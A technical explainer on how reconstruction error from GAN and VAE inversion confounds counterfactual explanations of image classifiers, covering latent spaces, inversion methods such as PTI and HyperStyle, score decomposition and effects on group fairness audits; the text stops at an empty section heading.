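# Reconstruction error in counterfactual explanations made with GANs and VAEs

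## Latent codes, reconstructions and counterfactual images

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to a class such as "smiling" or "not smiling". One way to explain its decision about a photograph is to make a very similar picture that it assigns to a different class, and then look at what changed. Researchers often make this second picture with a generative model, a network that produces images from short lists of numbers. Two common kinds are the generative adversarial network (GAN) and the variational autoencoder (VAE). To edit a real photograph with such a model, researchers first need to find a list of numbers from which the model can reproduce it. The reproduction is rarely exact, and the difference, called the reconstruction error, may affect the classifier's output.

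Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, used this method on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. They trained a small network as a smile classifier, which was right on 91% of test images, and trained StyleGAN3, a GAN, to generate faces. For each photograph, they searched for a code from which StyleGAN3 would produce roughly the same face. They then changed the code in small steps to move the classifier's smile probability towards a target of 0.25 for faces classified as smiling and 0.75 for all others. The image generated from the final code is the explanation, and they print it with the original photograph.

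Suppose the classifier labels the photograph as smiling and the new image as not smiling. The corners of the mouth have dropped a little, but the eyes also look slightly different and some of the hair has changed. Goldwasser and Hooker show three faces for which the latent code was a poor fit. Before any editing, the reproduction had altered the profile of one, the eyes of another and the hair of the third. Someone who sees only the photograph and the final image cannot tell whether the edit changed the classifier's answer or the reproduction had already changed it. There may not even have been an edit. Their algorithm checks the classifier's output on the unedited reproduction before taking a step, and if that output is already past the target, it returns the reproduction as the counterfactual without flagging that it did so.

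### Counterfactual explanations and why they need a generator

The idea of a counterfactual explanation did not start with images. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement of this form: the score was p because certain variables had certain values; if they had had these other values, and everything else had stayed the same, the score would have been p′. Ideally the values change as little as possible. To find such a case for an input x, they search for an x′ that makes

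λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

small, where f is the model, y′ is the output they want, d is a distance and λ is a weight that they raise until the output is close enough to y′. This works well for a table with a handful of meaningful columns, such as a law student's earlier grades and test scores. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has roughly 200,000 numbers, and hardly any of them means anything alone.

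The same search usually ends in noise when it is run on raw pixels. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would give it a chosen wrong label. For every network and sample they studied, they found a changed image, called an adversarial example, that a person could hardly tell from the original. AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled every changed photograph in one set "ostrich". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that simple linear classifiers have adversarial examples too. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial example is formally a counterfactual, but it explains nothing to a person, who can hardly see what changed. They suggest informally that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images,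 and conclude that a counterfactual has to be a possible image as well as a nearby one.

A counterfactual can also fail in the opposite way, by changing too much. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) note that an arbitrary photograph of a dog is a useless counterfactual for a photograph of a cat, because everything in it is different. They want a change that a person can see and name, such as larger pupils, which would lower the probability of "cat" by 10%.

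A generator helps because it limits the search to images that look like its training data. In *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019) used one to change a classifier's label for three faces from "young" to "old", without changing the generator's own age setting. The edits added eyeglasses to all three faces. Liu and colleagues then checked the training photographs and found that glasses were much more common among people labelled old. Imperceptible pixel noise would not have revealed this pattern. However, the generator usually cannot produce the exact photograph being explained.

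### GANs and VAEs

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a game between two networks. The generator G takes a code z, a random list of numbers, and turns it into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Training adjusts D to raise the average of

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

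over real images x and random codes z, and adjusts G to lower it. The analogy in the paper is a team of counterfeiters against the police. With unlimited capacity and ideal training, the generated images end up with the same distribution as the real ones and D outputs ½ everywhere. Actual networks fall short of this, and the paper already warns that G can collapse many different codes onto the same image, so that part of the variety in the data goes missing.

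A GAN's generator G turns codes into images. Training never requires G to reproduce a particular photograph, and it provides no method for finding a photograph's code. Finding the code for a given image is called inversion. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) trained an extra network, an encoder E, to do this in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*. They generated faces from random codes z and trained E to recover the codes by minimising the distance between z and E(G(z)). Because E learned only from generated faces, it is not guaranteed to find a good code for a real one. Other inversion methods include a separate search for every photograph, as in Goldwasser and Hooker's work.

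A VAE has an encoder from the start. In the design that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, proposed, the encoder takes an image and outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code. The code is z = μ + σε, with ε random, and a decoder turns z back into an image. Training raises the quantity

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation E[log p(x|z)] is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the original image given its code, so maximising it favours good reconstruction. The KL divergence measures how much the encoder's distribution of codes, q(z|x), differs from a fixed distribution p(z), typically a standard Gaussian. Penalising this divergence keeps the codes in one well-behaved region but makes reconstruction somewhat worse. The code is also usually much smaller than the image. For handwritten digits, Goldwasser and Hooker used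 a VAE that compresses 784 pixels into 64 numbers. A VAE can therefore give every image a code immediately, but the reconstruction loses detail.

### StyleGAN's latent spaces and latent traversal

Much of the GAN work on counterfactuals uses StyleGAN, a family of generators that Nvidia researchers introduced in 2018. Users can read or change the latent code at several points in a StyleGAN generator, and the choice of point affects how closely the generator can match a photograph and how cleanly they can edit the image.

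- **Z** is the space of the random input.
- **W** comes after a small network that transforms z into a new code w. All layers of the generator receive the same w.
- **W+** allows a different w for each layer. Early layers govern coarse structure such as pose, and late layers govern fine detail.
- **StyleSpace** comes one step later. Each layer multiplies its w by a matrix and adds a constant, and the results for all layers together form the StyleSpace code.

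Lang and colleagues chose StyleSpace because single coordinates there tend to control single visible attributes. Goldwasser and Hooker use the name more loosely, for a code of 512 numbers. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) goes further into the network and edits the intermediate features of StyleGAN2, known as the F space, because W loses too much detail in medical images.

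Latent traversal means moving a code along some direction and watching how the image and the classifier's output change. To find a direction, Denton and colleagues encoded labelled photographs of 800 faces with an attribute, such as heavy make-up, and 800 without it. They then fitted a linear classifier to separate the two groups of codes and took the direction perpendicular to its boundary. Moving a code forwards or backwards along that direction adds or removes make-up. They recorded how a smile classifier's output changed along these paths. The mouth looked nearly the same along many of them, but the smile classifier's prediction sometimes flipped, which suggests a bias.

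The directions do not fully separate one attribute from another. Moving along the make-up direction sometimes also changed the hair or a beard, because these attributes are correlated in the photographs. This error comes from the edit, so it would remain even if inversion were perfect.

### Four images and their notation

We need names for the photograph, its reconstruction, the edited version and the detail the reconstruction leaves out. For a VAE, G is the decoder.

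| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x | original | the real image whose classification needs explaining |
| z | latent code | the list of numbers that inversion finds for x |
| x̂ = G(z) | reconstruction | the image from the code before any edit |
| d | edit | the amount and direction by which the code moves |
| x̃ = G(z + d) | edited image | the image from the code after the edit |
| r = x − x̂ | residual | the pixel difference that inversion failed to capture |
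| s | score | the classifier's output before conversion to a probability (the logit); with two classes the decision changes at 0 |

The residual r can be harmless, containing only background texture, but it can also contain exactly the features the classifier uses. When Lang and colleagues trained a generator on retinal photographs without involving the disease classifier, all the images it generated were in the class "healthy". If such a generator reconstructed a photograph of a diseased eye, the reconstruction would probably lose the signs of disease, which would end up in r.

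### Measuring the difference between images

Pixel distances compare two images position by position. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences, and the mean squared error averages their squares. Both are easy to compute but match human vision poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance even though nobody would notice the shift.

LPIPS measures the perceptual distance between two images. It passes both images through a network already trained for another task and compares the network's internal features instead of the pixels. A lower value means the images are more alike. He and Gori use VGG16 as the network.

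Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a collection of generated images with those of a collection of real ones, and a low value means they are similar. It does not compare each reconstruction with its original, so a method could have a low FID even if it reconstructed every face as a realistic image of a different person.

For reconstructions of healthy brain scans from W+ codes, He and Gori report a mean squared error of 0.004, an LPIPS of 0.054 and an FID of 44. Adding the F-space step improved these to 0.0002, 0.004 and 2.6. The share of edited scans that a classifier put in the intended class changed little, from 94% to 91%, so it is evidently not a measure of how faithful the reconstructions are.

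A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the classifier's score is unchanged either, because none of these distances involves the classifier being explained. Adversarial examples prove that a tiny pixel difference can change a classifier's answer, but an optimiser chooses those differences for that purpose. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues needed targeted changes with a standard deviation of only about 0.06 to leave a classifier with no correct answers. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable but still left 51% correct. A residual is neither targeted nor random, so its effect on the score has to be measured.

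### Two changes in one comparison

Reconstruction error is a confound, meaning a second cause that varies together with the one under study. The original x becomes the edited image x̃ in two steps. Inversion replaces x with x̂, and the edit then replaces x̂ with x̃. Anyone who attributes the whole difference between x and x̃ to "less smile" is therefore including any changes that inversion made to the eyes and hair. Inversion and the edit also both contribute to the change in score, and their contributions can add up or partly cancel.

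Reconstruction error arises only with real images. Denton and colleagues measured their smile classifier on faces generated from random codes, so the starting image was exactly G(z) and there was no residual. Their results therefore describe the classifier's behaviour only on generated faces. Explaining a decision about a particular patient's scan or a particular person's photograph requires inverting that image.

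Reconstruction error remains a problem with newer generators. In *CLEAR*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use flow matching, which gradually transforms noise into an image, but they run it on codes from a VAE to save computation. They name changes from VAE reconstruction as one of two reasons why methods that work on these codes have been less faithful than methods that work on pixels. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) apply flow matching to the raw pixels instead.

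## How reconstruction error enters the measured effect of an edit

Someone who looks at a counterfactual explanation compares the original x with the edited image x̃. The matching change in the classifier's output is s(x̃) − s(x). Adding and subtracting the score of the reconstruction splits it into two parts:

s(x̃) − s(x) = [s(x̂) − s(x)] + [s(x̃) − s(x̂)] = b + e.

The reconstruction shift b = s(x̂) − s(x) is the change in score caused by inversion, and the edit effect e = s(x̃) − s(x̂) is the change caused by moving the code. The identity s(x̃) − s(x) = b + e is exact for any classifier and any generator, however bad the reconstruction. The scores s(x) and s(x̃) alone give only the sum of b and e, but running the classifier once more, on the reconstruction x̂, gives each separately.

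Suppose a smile classifier produces these outputs for one photograph:

| Image | Score | Probability of "smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| original x | −0.8 | 31.0% |
| reconstruction x̂ | −0.1 | 47.5% |
| edited image x̃ | +0.4 | 59.9% |

Of the apparent change of 1.2, inversion contributed 0.7 and the edit 0.5. The score crosses 0 during the edit, but only because inversion had already moved it most of the way there. Adding 0.5 to the original's score would bring it only to −0.3, a probability of 42.6%, and the classifier would still output "not smiling". This assumes that the edit would have the same effect on the original as on the reconstruction, which is often false. Inversion can also shift the score the other way. If b were −0.7, an edit that raised the score by 1.2 would appear to raise it by only 0.5.

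The change in probability can be split the same way, with 16.5 percentage points coming from inversion and 12.4 from the edit. Scores are still the better scale, because the probability curve is flat at its ends. Adding 0.5 to a score of −0.1 raises the probability by 12.4 points, but adding it to a score of −4 raises it by only 1.1. Denton and colleagues measured their smile classifier in probabilities and found that edits had a larger effect on faces with a smile probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The shape of the curve alone would produce some of that difference.

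If an edit has size zero (d = 0), then x̃ = x̂, e = 0, and the whole apparent change is the reconstruction shift b. Under the composition rule in causal theory, setting a variable to the value it already has must change nothing. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) applies this rule to images, so asking for a face with the age it already has should return the same face. A method that inverts the image breaks the rule whenever the residual is not zero, and b measures the resulting change in the score. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that skips inversion and instead moves the image's code by the difference between two directions, which the generator computes for the present and the requested attributes. When the attributes are the same, the directions cancel and the code does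 not change.

In a few artificial settings b is zero by design. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, drew images of a single red or green bar and trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. To test the effect of colour, they redrew each bar in the other colour, which nobody can do with a photograph of a face. They needed no inversion, so the whole change in output was the effect of the edit. The average effect was zero, even when 90% of the horizontal bars in the training data were red and 90% of the vertical ones green.

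### Why a small visible error can move the score

The reconstruction is x̂ = x − r. For a small residual, the change in score is approximately

b ≈ −∇s(x)·r,

where the gradient ∇s(x) lists how fast the score rises as each pixel value increases. The product multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the residual and adds up the results. For a larger residual the formula becomes exact if the gradient at x is replaced by the average gradient along the straight line from x to x̂.

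So b depends on both the size of the residual and how well it lines up with the gradient. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has n = 196,608 values. If every gradient entry has magnitude g and every residual entry has magnitude ε, the contributions add up to nεg when all the signs match. When the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the total is typically about √n·εg, which is smaller by a factor of √n, or about 443. If an aligned residual moves the score by 0.7, a random one with the same mean squared error typically moves it by 0.0016.

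Even partial alignment matters. If 51% of the signs match, the effect is about nine times that of a typical random residual.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses the same argument to explain why imperceptible changes can fool a linear classifier. No single pixel changes by more than ε, but the total effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Random noise with a mean of zero has no effect on average.

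Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derive how large a change must be to flip a classifier's decision. For a linear classifier in n dimensions, a change in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the shortest change that flips the decision. They prove a similar result for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary curves only slightly. If the change follows the most effective direction within a random m-dimensional subspace, the factor drops to √(n/m). For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the factor is 10, compared with 443 for a random direction in the image above.

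A real residual falls between these extremes, because inversion tends to lose particular details. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) shows inversion failing to reproduce a woman's earrings and the lettering on a man's hat. If a classifier relies on earrings, a residual that contains them is aligned with the classifier's gradient.

The geometry of generated images is another reason for concern. The images that a generator can produce form a thin surface inside the space of all possible images. *Near Perfect GAN Inversion* (2022) explains that inversion with a fixed generator can at best find the point on this surface nearest to the photograph. Where the surface is smooth, the residual is then perpendicular to it. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) argues that a classifier's gradient is also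 likely to be roughly perpendicular to the surface of realistic images, which is why following it in pixel space produces noise. An edit moves along the surface, but the residual points away from it, in directions where small pixel changes can have large effects. The residual and the gradient do not necessarily line up in most cases, since there are nearly 200,000 directions away from the surface.

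Visible reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether the classifier will keep its decision. In *OCTET*, Zemni, Chen and colleagues compared two ways of inverting driving scenes. The two had nearly the same LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, but the classifier kept its decision on 91.3% of the reconstructions from one and 73.0% from the other.

### When the edit has a different effect on the reconstruction

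Subtracting b leaves e, the effect of the edit on the reconstruction. The question was about the original, and the two effects can differ.

Call the pixel change that the edit makes Δ = x̃ − x̂. If it were possible to apply the same change directly to the original, its effect would be

e* = s(x + Δ) − s(x).

For a linear classifier, s(x) = w·x + c, both e and e* equal w·Δ, and subtraction gives the right answer. For other classifiers there is an interaction term, I = e − e*, and the full identity is

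s(x̃) − s(x) = b + e* + I.

For small changes, the interaction is I ≈ −rᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Each entry of H measures how much the effect of one pixel on the score depends on the value of another. The interaction is large when the edit changes a feature whose effect on the score depends on a detail that inversion lost.

Driving scenes offer a plausible case. Zemni and colleagues found that reconstructions from an earlier method, STEEX, sometimes lacked lane lines and brake lights. Imagine a classifier that decides whether a car should stop, with the score

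s = −1 + 0.5u + 1.5uv.

Here u is 1 if the car ahead is close and 0 if it is far away, and v is 1 if its brake lights are visibly on. This classifier takes brake lights into account only when the car is close. The photograph shows a distant car with its brake lights on, but the lights are not visibly on in the reconstruction. The edit brings the car closer.

| | Car far away | Car close | Effect of the edit |
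|---|---|---|---|
| Brake lights on (original) | −1 | +1 | 2.0 |
| Brake lights lost (reconstruction) | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The original and the reconstruction have the same score, so b = 0, and a check for changed decisions would find nothing wrong. But the measured edit effect is 0.5 instead of 2.0, and the decision for the edited image remains "don't stop", when the same edit to the real scene would have changed it to "stop". An explanation based on this result would understate how much the distance to the car ahead affects the decision.

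The example also shows that inversion's contribution can depend on whether inversion or the edit comes first. The method applies inversion first, and its contribution is then 0. If the edit came first and inversion then removed the brake lights, the score would fall from +1 to −0.5, a contribution of −1.5. The difference between the two contributions is the interaction term, and the order doesn't matter when this term is zero.

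The image x + Δ equals x̃ + r, the edited image with the residual added back. Computing its score would give e* directly, but adding lost detail to an image whose contents have moved can produce ghosts and double edges.

### Random shifts, systematic shifts and success rates

Over a collection of images, the average apparent change is the average of b plus the average of e. If b has an expected value of zero, its average approaches zero as the collection grows. For example, if b has a standard deviation of 0.7, the error left in the mean after 1,000 independent images is about 0.02. If the expected value of b is not zero, it biases the mean however many images are used.

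Averaging doesn't help with a single explanation, though. A patient who asks why the classifier flagged their scan gets the b of that scan.

It doesn't rescue success rates either. Many evaluations report the share of edited images that the classifier puts in the target class. Take the target class to be the side above 0. An edit succeeds if s(x) + b + e is positive, so an inversion shift towards the target can create a success and a shift away from it can destroy one. Here are four invented photographs with the same edit effect of 0.5, leaving interaction aside:

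| Original score | Shift b | Edited score | Counted as | Without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | +0.7 | +0.4 | success | −0.3, failure |
| −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | failure | +0.2, success |
| −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 | success | +0.2, success |
| −1.5 | +0.2 | −0.8 | failure | −1.0, failure |

The shift makes two of the four outcomes wrong, but the success rate stays at 50% because the two errors cancel. A success rate can therefore be correct even when some of the individual outcomes are wrong.

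Random reconstruction shifts often don't cancel out in the success rate, even when b averages zero. They make weak edits look better and strong edits look worse. Suppose a weak edit would leave the scores normally distributed around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an edit succeeds when the score is above 0. The edit would succeed on about 2% of images. Independent random shifts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.7 would raise that to about 12%, because many more images can cross 0 upwards than downwards. For a strong edit that would leave the scores around +1, the same shifts would lower the success rate from 98% to 88%.

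If inversion alone moves 10% of the photographs into the target class, even an edit that does nothing has a success rate of 10%.

Zemni and colleagues point out that neither the target class nor the classifier guides the decision changes that occur during reconstruction. These changes are therefore useless as explanations, but they can still occur more often in one direction, because reconstructions tend to drift towards what is common in the training data. In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022), one participant noticed that a reconstruction had erased a sweater's zipper, making it look like a shirt. Reconstructions that hide signs of disease would inflate the success rate of edits from "diseased" to "healthy" and lower it for edits in the opposite direction.

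Denton and colleagues counted flips in each direction separately for their edits, since flips from "smiling" to "not smiling" can cancel flips the other way in the average. The same count for unedited reconstructions would show whether inversion raised or lowered a particular success rate.

When a method keeps editing until it reaches the target, the size of the edit can hide the shift. The edit effect must be at least −s(x̂), which is −s(x) − b. If b points towards the target, a smaller edit is enough, and the classifier looks more sensitive than it is. If b points away, the method needs a larger edit. If inversion has already passed the target, as can happen with Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithm, no edit is needed.

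### Differences between groups

Researchers also use edits to audit classifiers for bias, for example by checking whether the same change has a larger effect on the faces of one group than another. For groups A and B, the difference between the average apparent effects is

(ē_A − ē_B) + (b̄_A − b̄_B),

where a bar marks an average over the group. Suppose the edit raises the score by 0.5 in both groups, but the average reconstruction shift is 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B. The apparent effects are 0.6 and 1.1. An auditor would conclude that the classifier is almost twice as sensitive to the edit in group B, when it responds to the edit in the same way for both.

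Subtracting b for each image removes this false difference, but not a difference in the interaction term. If inversion makes unusual faces more typical, e measures how the classifier treats those more typical faces, and a real bias against the unusual ones could go unnoticed.

There are good reasons to expect worse reconstruction for rare features and smaller groups. *InvGAN* (2021) reports lower quality for rare features such as microphones and hats. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) explains that an autoencoder trained on unbalanced data concentrates on the patterns of the larger group, so reconstruction error is higher for the smaller one. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) gives the example of restoring a noisy picture that could be a dog or a cat, when cats are rare. If the noise hides the difference, drawing a dog every time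 is the most accurate policy, but it turns every cat into a dog. The paper's real example is PULSE, a program that uses a generative model to sharpen low-resolution faces. It turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man.

*Near Perfect GAN Inversion* states that inversion with a fixed generator cannot accurately reproduce groups that are rare in the training data. It supports this with example photographs showing hairstyles, facial tattoos and jewellery that the training set lacked, rather than with error measurements for each group. *Toward responsible face datasets* (2023), which uses StyleGAN inversion to help generate faces from chosen demographic groups, also relied on visual comparison of reconstructions to choose its method.

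No published study appears to measure b by group for the kind of GAN inversion or VAE that counterfactual explanations use. The closest evidence comes from image compression, where a network also encodes a face into a small code and decodes it.

Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, trained nine such models, including VAEs, diffusion models and one that combines a VAE with a GAN. Two standard measures of image distortion were nearly identical for African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, and LPIPS was only slightly worse for African faces. But the accuracy of a skin-type classifier run on the reconstructions fell sharply for African faces at high compression and stayed fairly stable for the others, a difference that checking reconstruction error alone would have missed.

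Qiu and colleagues then found two causes. The decoder lightened some faces, and people who labelled the most compressed images were 32% less able to recognise the original skin type of African faces. The classifier lost more accuracy than the people did, which suggested that it had a separate problem. Blurring the original photographs, without compressing them, changed its answer for more than 30% of African faces and at most 6% of others. Both causes would affect b, so a difference in b between groups can come from the generator losing more for one group or from the classifier reacting more strongly to the same loss. In the second case the classifier is biased in how it handles blur, but that bias is not evidence about the effect of the edit.

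Training on one racially balanced dataset reduced the gap at moderate compression, but training on another didn't reduce it and sometimes made it worse. The gap also depended on the type of model, in a way that varied by feature. The GAN-based model had the smallest gap for skin type but the largest for eye shape.

The effect is weaker in medical images. Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, added realistic noise to chest X-rays, restored them with three kinds of network and ran a diagnostic classifier on the results. The classifier's average accuracy hardly changed. They tested 12 findings with each network, and the gap between the sexes changed significantly in eight of the 36 combinations, growing in all eight. The gap between age groups changed significantly in 12 combinations but grew in only four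 of them. Some changes were about five percentage points of sensitivity or specificity, though most were small compared with the classifier's existing bias. Brain scans showed no significant changes. These networks repaired damaged images rather than inverting clean ones, but the result shows that gaps between groups can change while overall accuracy stays stable.

Other results suggest that darker faces do not always fare worse. In *VibE* (2025), an expert who compared reconstructions from a VAE trained on CelebA thought it did fairly well across skin tones, but this was one person's judgement of one model. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) found that the order of skin tones from easiest to hardest to recognise was the same for a learned compressor as for conventional ones. The darkest tone was among the easiest and a medium-dark tone was the hardest, though some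 tones had only four to seven people each.

I expect b to differ between groups in at least some counterfactual audits, because Qiu and colleagues found a large gap in closely related models. The size and direction of the gap for GAN inversion are unknown, and their results suggest that both would depend on the generator, the classifier and the attribute.

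## Finding a GAN latent code for a real image

Nearly every method of GAN inversion tries to make the same quantity small:

L(G(z), x).

Here L is a distance between the reconstruction G(z) and the photograph x. The methods differ in the distance they use, the latent space they search, and whether they search separately for each photograph or train a network to predict the code. Researchers developed the main methods between 2016 and 2021, and GAN papers from 2025 and 2026 still use them. Some later methods add a term for the classifier being explained.

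### Optimising the code

The most direct method is gradient descent. The computer starts with an initial latent code, generates an image from it and measures the image's distance from the photograph. Because the generator is differentiable, the computer can calculate how a small change in each number of the code would affect the distance. It changes all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, then repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times, keeping the generator fixed.

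Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, applied this to StyleGAN. Searching W, with its single code of 512 numbers, gave poor results. They searched W+ instead, which has 9,216 numbers for the generator's 18 layers. Their loss was

‖φ(G(w)) − φ(x)‖² + ‖G(w) − x‖²,

with each term averaged over the number of values in it. The second term is the mean squared error between pixels. In the first, φ stands for the features that the image classifier VGG-16 computes at four of its layers, so this term works much like LPIPS. With the pixel term alone, the search got the general colours right but smoothed away details, even on faces. With both terms, 5,000 steps took a little under seven minutes per image.

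Their reconstruction of a photograph of Barack Obama is a good likeness, but it is slightly too smooth and lacks minor details, partly because of how they measured the distance. VGG-16 was trained on small images, so they shrank both pictures from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side before computing the features. Detail lost in the shrinking could then affect only the pixel term, which tends to produce blurry images. A classifier that works on the full-size photograph might still depend on that detail.

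The position of the face also affects the search. When Abdal and colleagues shifted a face 140 pixels to the right, the search failed to produce a valid face. Researchers therefore usually align and crop a photograph before inverting it. The classifier's score for the original should come from the same cropped version, or the difference between the original's score and the reconstruction's will include the effect of cropping.

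Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, the paper that introduced StyleGAN2, made the opposite choice of latent space. They kept to W, because a code in W+ can reproduce pictures that the generator would never produce in normal use. Their method, usually called StyleGAN2 projection, minimises

LPIPS(x, G(w, n)) + αR(n).

Here n stands for the noise maps, grids of random numbers that StyleGAN adds at its layers to vary fine details. Because the search adjusts them along with w, part of the picture can end up in the noise maps instead of the code. The penalty R(n) prevents this by discouraging correlations between neighbouring noise values. The search starts at the average of 10,000 random codes and runs for 1,000 steps. For the first 750 steps, the method also adds a shrinking amount of random noise to w to search more of the space.

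### Predicting the code with an encoder

An encoder E does the expensive work once. Training adjusts its weights to minimise

Σ L(G(E(xᵢ)), xᵢ)

over a large collection of images xᵢ, again with the generator fixed. Inverting a new photograph then takes a single pass through E.

Denton and colleagues trained their encoder on generated faces. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing*, compared an encoder of this kind with their own, which learned from real photographs and received its error signal through the generator. The mean squared error in reconstructing real faces was 0.507 for the encoder trained on generated faces and 0.062 for theirs.

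Two well-known encoders for StyleGAN are pSp (pixel2style2pixel) and e4e (encoder for editing). pSp outputs a separate code for every layer. For faces, its loss includes an identity term, which rewards reconstructions that a face-recognition network scores as similar to the original. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) introduced e4e, which builds on pSp. To help with editing, e4e outputs one base code and a small offset from it for each of the other layers.

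Predicting the latent code in a single pass often leaves a visible error in the reconstruction. ReStyle, which Alaluf, Tov and colleagues (2021) reuse in *HyperStyle*, uses several passes. Each pass after the first predicts a correction to the current code, and the reconstruction gradually gets closer to the photograph.

### Refining a prediction

Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, a code from which every small change makes the match worse even though a much better code exists elsewhere. In *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*, Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) ran into this problem with the smaller GANs of the time, which they trained on products such as shoes and handbags. They would have needed more than 100 random starting codes per photograph to get a stable reconstruction.

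Their encoder got stuck less often. They attribute this to its limited capacity: one network has to handle every training image, so what it learns from one photograph also helps with similar ones. But its predictions were seldom exact, so their hybrid method uses each prediction as the starting point for gradient descent.

A good start doesn't prevent the search from wandering off to a code that reproduces the pixels but makes little sense to edit. The in-domain method of Zhu, Shen and colleagues therefore adds a third term to the objective:

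‖x − G(z)‖ + λ₁‖φ(x) − φ(G(z))‖ + λ₂‖z − E(G(z))‖.

The first two terms compare pixels and features. For the third, the method generates an image from the current code z, encodes that image and compares the result with z. This term is large if z has moved to a region where the encoder would never place such an image, so minimizing it moves z back.

They then inverted 500 images with each method and reported time and error together:

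| Method | Time per image | Mean squared error, faces | Mean squared error, towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on generated images | 0.008 s | 0.507 | 0.455 |
| Encoder trained on real images | 0.017 s | 0.062 | 0.071 |
| Hybrid (in-domain) | 8 s | 0.030 | 0.052 |
| Optimisation | 290 s | 0.026 | 0.068 |

StyleGAN's pixel values normally run from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.030 means that a typical colour value is off by 0.17, or about 9% of the full range. On faces, optimisation was slightly more accurate than the hybrid but took 36 times as long. On towers, it was both slower and less accurate than the hybrid, so it had failed to find the best codes even after almost five minutes.

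### Tuning the generator to one photograph

All of these methods leave the generator unchanged. Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, changed the generator too. They compare this to throwing a dart and then moving the board to make up for a near miss. Their method, Pivotal Tuning Inversion (PTI), has two steps:

1. Use StyleGAN2 projection to find a code w_p in W. The image from this code resembles the photograph but may differ visibly from it.
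2. Hold w_p fixed and adjust the generator's weights θ to minimise LPIPS(x, G(w_p; θ)) + λ‖x − G(w_p; θ)‖².

An optional third term limits the damage that tuning otherwise does to images from codes far away from w_p. At every step, the method picks a random code, moves a fixed distance from w_p towards it, and penalises any difference between the images that the original and tuned generators produce at that point.

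On face photographs from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, PTI reduced the error by a wide margin:

| Method | LPIPS | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| e4e | 0.40 | 0.050 |
| Optimisation in W | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| Optimisation in W+ | 0.34 | 0.043 |
| PTI | 0.09 | 0.014 |

It was also the only one of the four methods to reproduce difficult details such as face paint and hands.

These figures describe the reconstruction before any edit, which is what the second step trains the generator to produce accurately. The main loss involves only one code, w_p, but an explanation also needs the image at w_p + d. Roich and colleagues show edits of pose, age and expression that preserve heavy make-up and elaborate hairstyles. A user still has to check each edit, because a small residual in x̂ doesn't imply that x̃ kept the restored details.

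PTI takes up to a minute per photograph. *HyperStyle* replaces the tuning with a prediction. A second network, called a hypernetwork, receives the photograph and a first reconstruction and outputs a set of changes Δ to the generator's weights, which become

θ(1 + Δ).

StyleGAN2 has about 30 million weights, and a hypernetwork that predicted a separate change for each one would need more than three billion weights. Alaluf and colleagues cut this to 332 million, partly by predicting only one change per channel of each filter. Their method starts from an e4e code in W and runs five passes, following ReStyle. They report that its reconstructions are comparable to those from optimisation and that it runs at nearly interactive speed. In their tests, optimisation took 228 seconds per image and PTI took 56 seconds.

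Their LPIPS for both of these slower methods was 0.09. For PTI, this agrees with Roich and colleagues, but for optimisation it is about a quarter of the value in the table above. Different search settings or ways of computing LPIPS could explain the gap. LPIPS values are therefore safe to compare within one paper's table, but not between papers.

### Why an exact match rarely exists

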